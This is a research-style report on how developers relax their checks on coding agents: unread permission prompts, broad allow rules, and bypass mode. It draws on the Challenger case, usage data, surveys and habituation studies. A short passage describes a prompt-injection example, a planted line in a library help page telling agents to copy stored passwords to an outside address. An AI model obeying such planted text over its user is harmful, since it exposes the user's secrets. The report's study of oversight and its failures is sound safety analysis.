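# Normalization of Deviance Among Individual Developers Adopting Autonomous Agents

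## What is normalization of deviance, and what have developers been said to normalize?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a practice that breaks a safety standard, because repeated use has brought no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA, the US space agency, came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI systems that take actions on their own. A common kind is the coding agent, which carries out programming tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other tools in a loop. A developer can check each action before the agent takes it or let the agent proceed unchecked. The worry is that developers will gradually stop checking simply because nothing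 has gone wrong yet.

Whether NASA is a good model for that drift depends on details that short versions of the story leave out.

### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol made each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint, a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup, kept the burning gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

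Hot gas burned an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers who took apart the recovered boosters found that the gas had eroded 0.053 inch of a primary ring. NASA kept flying, and for two years such damage was rare. After a flight in February 1984 came back with two damaged rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held, which left a margin of about 5 percent. NASA relied on that margin to clear the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", even though the design had ruled out such damage.

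Within fifteen months, the damage had exceeded the calculated maximum. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring for the first time. Two weeks later Thiokol told NASA that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". After a flight in April 1985, engineers found a primary ring that had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal flag on a serious safety problem, and then waived it before every later flight.

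The engineers explained the April damage by saying that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal. They settled on a higher pressure, but the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes let in jets of gas. At the booster's nozzle joint, the Commission counted damage on 12 percent of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the next. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol admitted that they had known of the connection between test pressure and damage. A member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had gone up as the damage went up, and Mulloy agreed.

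In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she reconstructed these decisions from NASA's files and found the same five-step sequence in launch after launch. Inspection turned up a signal of possible danger, NASA officially acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the acceptance became a precedent. The next review measured new damage against that precedent instead of the original design, so nobody ever had to approve a large step. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, compared the engineers' past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

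On the evening of 27 January 1986, with unusually cold weather forecast for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The seals failed, Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died.

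The engineers lacked a convincing case that evening, although the data for one existed. Those on the call looked only at flights that had come back with damage, which showed no relationship between damage and temperature from 53 to 75°F. Adding the undamaged flights would have shown that all four launches at 63°F or below had produced damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

### Following the rules

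The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, likened NASA's conduct to Russian roulette, in that each launch went ahead because the agency had got away with the last one. Vaughan started from a similar view and picked the case as an example of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her work, she checked three of the most disputed rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that none was actually a violation. A waiver, for instance, which had sounded to the Commission like a decision to ignore a rule, was a signed document that recorded an extra review and allowed an exception based on it. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because a NASA procedure required engineers to decide whether they could accept the remaining risk.

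Vaughan concluded that no one had knowingly gambled and that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster". The analyses and the safe returns had persuaded both engineers and managers that the boosters were safe to fly. The deviance her term refers to is visible only to outsiders or in hindsight. She also found the Commission's picture of prudent engineers and reckless managers one-sided. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch.

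The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with Vaughan, arguing that someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff did not see their launches that way. The Board's agreement is not independent support, since Vaughan worked on its report and wrote one of the chapters.

The case against Vaughan's reading rests mostly on the last months before the launch. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to a vice-president of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. A colleague told others working on the O-rings that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. Vaughan answers that "catastrophe", the alarming word in Boisjoly's memo, was a routine NASA category that covered over 700 parts, and that Boisjoly too had accepted the risk before the final evening. Her point about the word is fair, but it does little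 to explain away his stated fear. Boisjoly disliked her account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her claim probably holds better for the group than for each member, since the dominant view was that flying was safe but some of the engineers closest to the O-rings had begun to doubt it.

Vaughan gives three causes for the drift and thinks no single one would have been enough. The first, which she calls the production of culture, is that the engineers built up their own belief about what was acceptable, flight by flight. The second, the culture of production, is that the agency was short of money and time, and trading some safety against cost and schedule was ordinary professional conduct. The third, structural secrecy, is that the agency's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though the damage was common knowledge among those who worked on the boosters. Day-long arguments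 among engineers were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review. Consistent with this, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol had first advised in writing against the launch.

### A session with a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run on a developer's own computer with access to the files and stored logins there. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project's files, edits one and runs the tests. It finds that it needs a newer version of a library (a package of ready-made code), so it downloads that version and runs the tests again. Then it uses the login on the machine to send the finished change to the team's shared repository.

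At several of these points the agent may stop and show a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before it takes an action. How often that happens depends on the settings, which Anthropic explains in Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*. In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. For the session above, the prompts would fall roughly like this:

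| Step | Manual mode | Manual mode, with an allow rule for the test command | Bypass mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the project's files | no prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| Edit a file | prompt | prompt | no prompt |
| Run the tests | prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| Download the library | prompt | prompt | no prompt |
| Send the change to the repository | prompt | prompt | no prompt |

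An allow rule is a saved setting that approves a class of actions in advance, so no prompt appears. A rule for a single test command makes sense, because it lets little through and the developer would otherwise approve that command dozens of times a day. Broader rules are riskier, and one that covers every command lets nearly everything through.

Bypass mode, which users often call "YOLO mode", turns off nearly all permission prompts. Rules the user has written to block an action, or to make the agent ask first, still apply. The agent also asks before running commands that would delete certain critical locations, unless the user turns that prompt off too. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether an action may run.

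A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can read, change or reach. Inside a sandbox that held only the project and had no network connection, the agent could edit the file and run the tests, but it could not download the library, use the developer's login or access any other folder. Unlike a permission prompt, which protects developers only if they notice that something is wrong, a sandbox limits the harm from actions that nobody noticed, though it also blocks some useful actions.

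Anthropic lists bypass mode as suitable for "Isolated containers and VMs only", meaning set-ups that wall the agent off from the rest of the computer. A developer who runs bypass mode directly on a work laptop therefore deviates from the tool maker's written guidance about as clearly as a burned O-ring deviated from its design. The case is harder when a developer leaves the prompts on but approves them unread, because no setting has changed even though the check no longer works.

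### Mistakes and attacks

An unchecked agent can do harm just by making a mistake. When asked to clean up after the tests, it might delete a folder holding the only copy of somebody's data or send a half-finished change to the whole team. A developer who has watched an agent do two hundred similar jobs has some evidence of how often it makes such mistakes, at least on jobs of that kind.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user. In the session above, someone might have planted a line in the library's help page telling AI agents to copy any stored passwords to an outside address. The agent's language model receives both the help page and the developer's request as text, and it may follow the planted line instead of the request. Two hundred clean sessions are weak evidence that the agent is safe from this, because it may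 be that nobody has yet planted such a line where this agent would find it.

The O-ring comparison fits agents' mistakes better than it fits attacks on them. Gas burned the O-rings on flights that returned safely, so NASA's engineers had damage to measure, which they eventually explained away. An agent's small mistake, caught in time, gives a developer a similar warning. Developers get no such warning about attacks if their agents have never encountered an injected instruction.

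### From NASA to AI agents

Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, applied Vaughan's term to the software industry well before AI agents arrived, using anecdotes from the author's own working life. Rehberger's essay on the blog Embrace the Red starts from the unreliability of language models, which do not consistently follow their instructions, especially when an attacker can insert text into what they read. Companies nonetheless treat model output as dependable and let it trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they lower their guard, and some stop having a person check at all because "it worked last time". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's statement that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

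Willison took up the essay because of an existing worry that people might not care about prompt injection unless a headline-grabbing case caused real economic harm. Willison, who has also forecast such a disaster, summarizes Vaughan's idea as organizations ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards, getting away with it, and making that attitude part of their culture. This summary is slightly inaccurate, because the engineers Vaughan studied followed their protocols in full and accepted the damage through them. The companies Rehberger describes, which skip human oversight, are closer to Willison's summary than to NASA. But people at both NASA and these companies inferred present safety from past success.

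The difference matters in practice because stricter enforcement helps when people ignore a rule but does much less when everyone already follows it. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stay closer to Vaughan on this point. They apply the term to the laboratories that build AI and doubt that new rules alone would help there, since the drift happens through rule-following. They take four mechanisms from the literature on organizational failure: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

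Rehberger wrote mainly about companies and vendors, and Vaughan herself, in the magazine Astronomy, calls normalization of deviance an organizational phenomenon. It is unclear whether the concept applies to a developer working alone. A run of luck can falsely reassure one person, and freelancers face deadlines as NASA managers do. But structural secrecy comes from hierarchy and the division of labour, and a lone developer has no oversight to erode. Lone developers also don't have to record and sign for an acceptable level of risk before each session, so their standards might slip faster than NASA's did. It is also possible that thousands of developers slip separately, each for private reasons, without forming a shared norm.

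## How common are the risky practices, and are they spreading?

A developer can stop checking an agent by approving prompts without reading them, by writing allow rules so broad that few prompts appear, or by turning on bypass mode. Anthropic's usage data and two surveys suggest that all three practices are common among coding agent users. There is less evidence that they are becoming more common, and hardly any of it comes from tracking the same developers over time, as Vaughan did with NASA's engineers.

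### Usage data from Claude Code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Two of them cover shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand (June 2026) | 49.5% |
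| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

An approval rate of 97 percent does not prove carelessness, because a developer who read every prompt closely might approve just as many. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Most of the paid testers in an experiment by the company approved a plainly dangerous command, which is better evidence of inattention. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't simply agree to everything.

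The approval rate has gone up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put it at 93 percent, with refusals falling from 7 in every 100 prompts to 3 in about five months. Developers may have been reading prompts less carefully, but Anthropic also released newer models in between, and a better agent makes fewer requests worth refusing. Anyone who moved to bypass mode or auto mode also dropped out of the count. If those were mostly people who approved everything anyway, their leaving would have lowered the rate, which makes the rise a little more striking. Still, neither post explains how Anthropic counted, and two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

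The allow rules are more worrying because many are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or start any other command, so an agent with standing permission to run Python can do practically anything, even though the rule can look narrow. It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24 percent of active users have a broad rule. On either reading, at least about 24 percent of active users had left the prompts on but allowed most of what the prompts are meant to catch.

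The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace everyone would have one within a year, so the growth has to slow eventually. Some of it probably comes from rules accumulating. A rule stays in force until somebody deletes it, so the longer people use the tool, the more of them will have one, even if they write new rules no more readily than before. This also means that a rule written in a moment of impatience can remove a check for months.

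The 62 percent figure is the least useful of the four because it combines developers who work in bypass mode every day with those who tried it once and those who clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command.

The 25 percent figure is more informative because it counts how people actually start their work, although a small number of heavy users could account for many of the sessions. It also covers only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 such sessions, mentions that non-interactive use, which it excludes, makes up a substantial share of activity. In a non-interactive run, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. In the sessions the study did cover, a person typically gives about four instructions, and each sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than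 a hundred. Many of those actions only read files, but a session in bypass mode could easily include a dozen that would otherwise have needed approval.

Anthropic had a motive for publishing these numbers. Both the March and the August post promote auto mode, and the case for it is stronger if people are bad at reading prompts. Combining bypass mode with "don't ask again" to reach 62 percent helps that case. Outsiders cannot check the data, which cover only one company's tool. But a count of settings leaves little room for interpretation, and reporting that a quarter of sessions start in a mode Anthropic has called "unsafe in most situations" is unflattering to the company. The counts are probably about right, but Anthropic's further claim that many users approve prompts by reflex needs independent evidence.

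### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64 percent did so often or very often. The share for any single type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for reaching the internet or outside services. The 64 percent therefore includes people who approve only web searches this way. The 21 percent may be the more serious finding, since an attacker using prompt injection would want stored passwords.

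General carelessness does not explain these answers. About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61 percent of this group often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code, and they can do so with the finished changes in front of them. A permission prompt interrupts them mid-task, and they have to judge an action that has not happened yet. Reviewing the code later may not reveal an action such as copying a password somewhere, because it need not leave any trace in the code.

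For six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without reading than the other respondents did.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey with 115 respondents, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle a request:

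| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the same survey, 70.1 percent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the 47.7 percent who said they read the requests carefully. Some respondents therefore seem to overestimate how vigilant they are. One interviewee explained the temptation to stop reading by saying that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

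The 20.6 percent who approve by default is compatible with the 64 percent that Wu and colleagues found, because the 64 percent would also include developers who read most prompts but regularly approve one kind of action without checking it. The eight people missing from the permission questions had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of them may have been running their agents with the prompts turned off, and the survey should have asked those people in particular. Still, counting all eight as approving by default would only raise the share to about 26 percent.

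A third survey is somewhat more reassuring. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 1,100 people in April 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. But a developer can require approval and then give it without looking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and almost the same share said they often approved something without close review. These surveys suggest that developers more often keep the approval check and neglect it than switch it off.

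Attitudes have not relaxed to the same degree. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions, and 62 percent about unsafe commands. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, only 6.6 percent trusted AI output for many tasks including important decisions at work, while 48 percent trusted it when they could easily verify it. Many developers seem to have loosened their habits without becoming convinced that this is safe, whereas at NASA, on Vaughan's account, most engineers came to believe that the boosters were safe to fly.

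### How far to trust the surveys

The surveys probably understate how much goes unchecked. People tend to overstate their own diligence in surveys, and someone who habitually approves prompts without reading them may not even notice doing it. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about allow rules. A developer with a rule that lets all Python programs run without asking sees few prompts and can honestly claim to read those.

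Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. Wu and colleagues found most of their respondents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and the rest through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Salerno and colleagues used professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, and over half of their survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People who volunteer for a survey about agents and permissions may well have stronger views than the average developer. Nearly a third of Wu and colleagues' respondents were freelance or independent developers, which is a strength of the sample because they are much more like the individual developers this report covers than NASA's engineers are.

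Wu and colleagues also had to discard most of the responses they received. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 for faults such as duplicate entries and failed attention checks, including five in which the respondent admitted to being a bot or a language model. They then dropped 251 that took under 13 minutes, and seven more after reading the answers. This strictness makes sense because AI agents can now fill in surveys convincingly. But some of the 251 may have come from real developers in a hurry, and people who rush through a questionnaire may rush through permission prompts too. The main results went in the same direction among the LinkedIn and Prolific respondents, which is reassuring because no Prolific respondents were dropped for finishing too quickly.

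### Settings files in public view

Many developers publish their agents' configuration files with their code on GitHub, so researchers can inspect some permissions directly instead of asking developers about them. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 published agent set-ups in September 2026. Only 67 of them (2.5 percent) had a settings entry that allowed all shell commands or gave broad access to something equally powerful, such as Python. Among the 533 set-ups with a settings file or a similar component, the share was 12.6 percent. A "skill", a reusable package of instructions for an agent, can also approve tools in advance. In 3.8 percent of the set-ups, a skill approved tools too broadly.

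*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a related question. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, 31 (0.5 percent) declared any explicit permissions, strict or loose, compared with 33 percent of the files that control automated jobs on GitHub. The 0.5 percent is only a rough indication, and some of the agent files contain only written instructions, where one would not expect to find permissions. The agent files were also much newer, with a median age of four months, compared with seventeen for the GitHub job files. Still, developers who publish their set-ups do not yet seem to make a habit of writing down what an agent may do.

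These percentages are far below Anthropic's but don't contradict them, because a published file contains only what someone was willing to share with a team or with strangers. Developers usually keep their personal allow rules in a private file on their own machines, and they can choose bypass mode at the start of each session. Kapner and colleagues also searched in places that favour projects advertising their agent tools, so their sample does not represent GitHub as a whole, let alone all developers.

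Even a published rule is easy to misread. The scanner that Kapner and colleagues used first treated broad permission for "find", a file-searching command, as dangerous, because "find" can also launch other commands. The researchers withdrew 62 findings because, according to Claude Code's documentation, the automatic approval doesn't cover that use. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, also warn that agents leave only partial traces on GitHub. The scans show that some people publish very broad permissions, which others may adopt by copying the set-up, but they don't measure how many developers work that way.

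### Bypass mode inside a container

Some of the sessions in Anthropic's 25 percent were probably not deviant, because the company's guidance allows bypass mode inside an isolated container. Anthropic does not report where the sessions ran, so the share that broke its guidance could in principle be anything up to 25 percent.

Developers take isolation into account when granting permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees paid less attention to prompts there.

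There are also reasons to doubt that isolation accounts for most of the 25 percent. Anthropic's March post describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Bypass mode takes no maintenance, and developers who turn to it because they are tired of interruptions are probably less likely than others to configure a container first. Even inside a container, an agent with an open network connection and a working login can send data out or damage a shared repository.

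Wu and colleagues indirectly tested whether developers give agents more autonomy mainly because they have other protections in place. If so, those who granted more autonomy should have reported more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in eleven kinds of work with ten safeguards and found no significant link in any of the 110 pairs. Greater autonomy was associated with more unread approvals in 48 of 77 comparisons. With about 200 respondents, the survey could have missed a weak link, and granting autonomy is not the same as using bypass mode. Still, the survey is the best available hint that many developers who give agents more autonomy do not compensate with other safeguards.

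Not every unread approval counts as deviance either. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat the practice as a habit, not a mistake. For example, an unread approval for listing the files in a folder breaks no reasonable standard. Deviance is clearer when a respondent often approved access to secrets or destructive commands without looking and no other safeguard was in place. The surveys cover the approvals but not which other safeguards were in place each time.

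### More users, or less careful ones?

Agent use has grown. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools of any kind rose from 44 percent in the company's 2023 annual survey to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The share using agents rose from 31 percent in the 2025 survey to 59 percent in the April 2026 poll, and the share using them daily rose from 14 to 37 percent.

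That comparison is shaky because the two groups of respondents probably differed somewhat. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more than 49,000 developers took part in the 2025 survey, while the poll had 1,100 respondents. The share who used no AI at all also rose from 14 to 21 percent between the two, which is unlikely within the same population in a year when AI use was growing everywhere else.

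The newest figure is not comparable with the earlier ones either. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the use of coding agents at 66 percent, but only among respondents who use AI. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that respondents to these surveys are self-selected and that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026.

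GitHub data provide evidence that does not depend on who answers a survey. Robbes and colleagues report that between 15 and 20 percent of projects there had adopted coding agents to some extent in 2025. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, the share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Two different methods thus indicate that the use of agents roughly doubled in about a year. If the proportion of users who skip the checks had stayed the same, the number of developers skipping them would also have roughly doubled.

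More of these developers may also be working alone. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of respondents who were the only person in their organization rose from 3.9 percent in 2025 to 10.5 percent in 2026. Changes in who answered could explain part of the increase, but if it is real, more developers have no colleague who might notice a bad habit.

Normalization of deviance requires people to become more accepting of a practice, not just more numerous, and none of this amounts to that. Anthropic's rising share of users with allow rules could reflect growing acceptance, but it could also come from the arrival of new users. Suppose 40 of 100 users have a broad rule in January, and by June another 100 people have joined, 60 of whom write such a rule in their first week. The share has risen from 40 to 50 percent although nobody has changed their habits. With agent use growing this fast,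 many of the people in Anthropic's June figures must have been fairly new to agents.

Researchers would have to follow the same developers from their first session onwards to tell whether individuals are becoming less careful or the mix of developers is changing. Wu and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues each surveyed their respondents only once. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is the nearest thing to a measure of change. These respondents were describing their own behavior and had little reason to invent the change, but their answers rely on memory and don't show how large it was.

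Some evidence also suggests that, as of late summer 2026, developers had not settled on a shared norm for how much autonomy to give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 percent. If developers shared rules about what an agent may do alone, the kind of work would probably matter more and the individual less.

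Anthropic is best placed to settle the matter, because its records could show how approval rates and settings change for people who started in the same month. Those records are becoming less useful for this, however, because on 14 August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on. The people who still answer prompts by hand will increasingly be those who chose to, so their approval rate will be a poor guide to how the rest would have behaved.

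## Why does one developer's caution wear off?

A third of the respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests. Some may have stopped noticing the prompts. Others may still notice them but have concluded from a long run of sessions without problems that the agent is safe. Others may have seen something nearly go wrong and taken the lack of harm as a sign that the set-up can handle mistakes. Any of this can happen to a developer working alone, but the remedies differ. A redesigned prompt might regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing prompts, but it would do little for someone who reads every one and believes the agent is harmless.

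### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal that recurs without consequence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. They unconsciously compare later warnings with that model, and if the two seem to match, they rely on the model and look less closely at the screen. A developer who has approved fifty requests to run the tests may therefore treat the fifty-first request as another test run, even if it contains a different command.

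The researchers scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people for about half an hour a day over five days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary software screens. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed color, gained a symbol or moved. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of points where participants' eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined less for the warnings that varied.

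Those participants faced no penalty for ignoring a warning, so the researchers' second experiment is more relevant to developers. For three weeks, 102 university students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers secretly ran, which listed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

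At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 percent. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, about a third of them for dangerous apps. A developer using a coding agent may see dozens of prompts a day, hardly any of them dangerous, so habituation could well set in faster.

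Habituation may explain only part of the decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and could have learned that the warnings didn't matter. But this was equally true of both groups, and the researchers assigned students to them at random, so the 21-point gap at the end must come from how the warnings looked. This is good evidence that attention plays a large part. The 11-point decline among students with changing warnings is harder to interpret. It could be habituation that the new designs failed to prevent, growing confidence, or boredom with the study.

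A break from warnings seems to help. The odds that a student would reject a dangerous app were roughly twice as high after at least a day without warnings, although the estimate is imprecise. Developers who use an agent every day get few such breaks.

### Warnings that are usually false

Repetition does not make people ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in normal use. The table shows the share that users clicked past.

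| Type of warning | Chrome | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site may install harmful software | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 70.2% | 33.0% |

The first two kinds of warning were nearly always correct. The identity warning (usually called an SSL warning) can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but it also appears when a site's owner has set the site up incorrectly. Users seem to have paid more attention to the warnings that were usually right.

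Chrome's identity warnings also fit the idea of fatigue. Users clicked past the most common error 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for expired certificates, which were about a third as common. About half of the clicks past the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. However, Akhawe and Felt could not follow individual users over time, and the two errors may appear on different kinds of site. Their evidence for habituation is weaker than that of Vance and colleagues, but it comes from millions of people browsing as they normally would.

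Permission prompts resemble the identity warnings more than they resemble the other two. If most prompts are for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic believes, a developer learns that the right answer is nearly always yes. Even developers who take security seriously would then probably approve quickly and often.

Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site with an identity error, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the extra warnings may have tired Chrome's users and contributed to the gap between the two browsers. If so, a narrow allow rule could preserve a developer's caution by removing forty prompts about the same test command and leaving the more informative ones.

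There is little reason to assume that developers will resist habituation because they know more about computers. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked past 34.8 percent of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. However, the pattern did not hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise.

Some people may never have been cautious. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, before installation, and users had to accept all of them or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 choosing and installing apps in a laboratory. In each group, only 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42 percent did not know that permissions existed. Most survey respondents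 said they had cancelled an installation because of permissions at least once, but only 20 percent of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail.

Even attentive users often misunderstood what they were approving. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Developers understand their tools better than the average phone owner, but a long shell command can still be hard to judge in a few seconds. Someone who has never been able to judge such commands loses little by no longer reading them. Felt and colleagues questioned people only once, so their results can't show attention fading, but they do show that people can approve requests carelessly without ever having read them carefully.

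### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic directly tested attention to permission prompts in the experiment it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behavior was being studied. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

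The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals imply the following overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught very little that auto mode missed, but about one command in ten got past both. Willison accepts that frequent approval requests do not produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent. The comparison may also favor auto mode somewhat, because Anthropic designed it to block the kinds of action the company considers clearly dangerous.

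Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. The testers' decline looks like habituation within a single sitting. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the later group, and that would account for part of the decline instead of fatigue.

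About 83 percent of testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session, before fatigue had much time to build up. That may be more striking than the later increase of only about 12 percentage points. Many testers may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, or may never have read such prompts closely.

They may also have felt safe. The testers were not working on their own projects, and would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a folder in somebody else's test environment. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, in which 46 percent of participants said they had clicked past a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If the same share of the 910 approvals in Anthropic's experiment happened only for these reasons, about 490 testers, nearly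 half of the total, would still have approved a dangerous command for some other reason. This rough adjustment suggests that the artificial setting exaggerates the problem but does not fully explain it.

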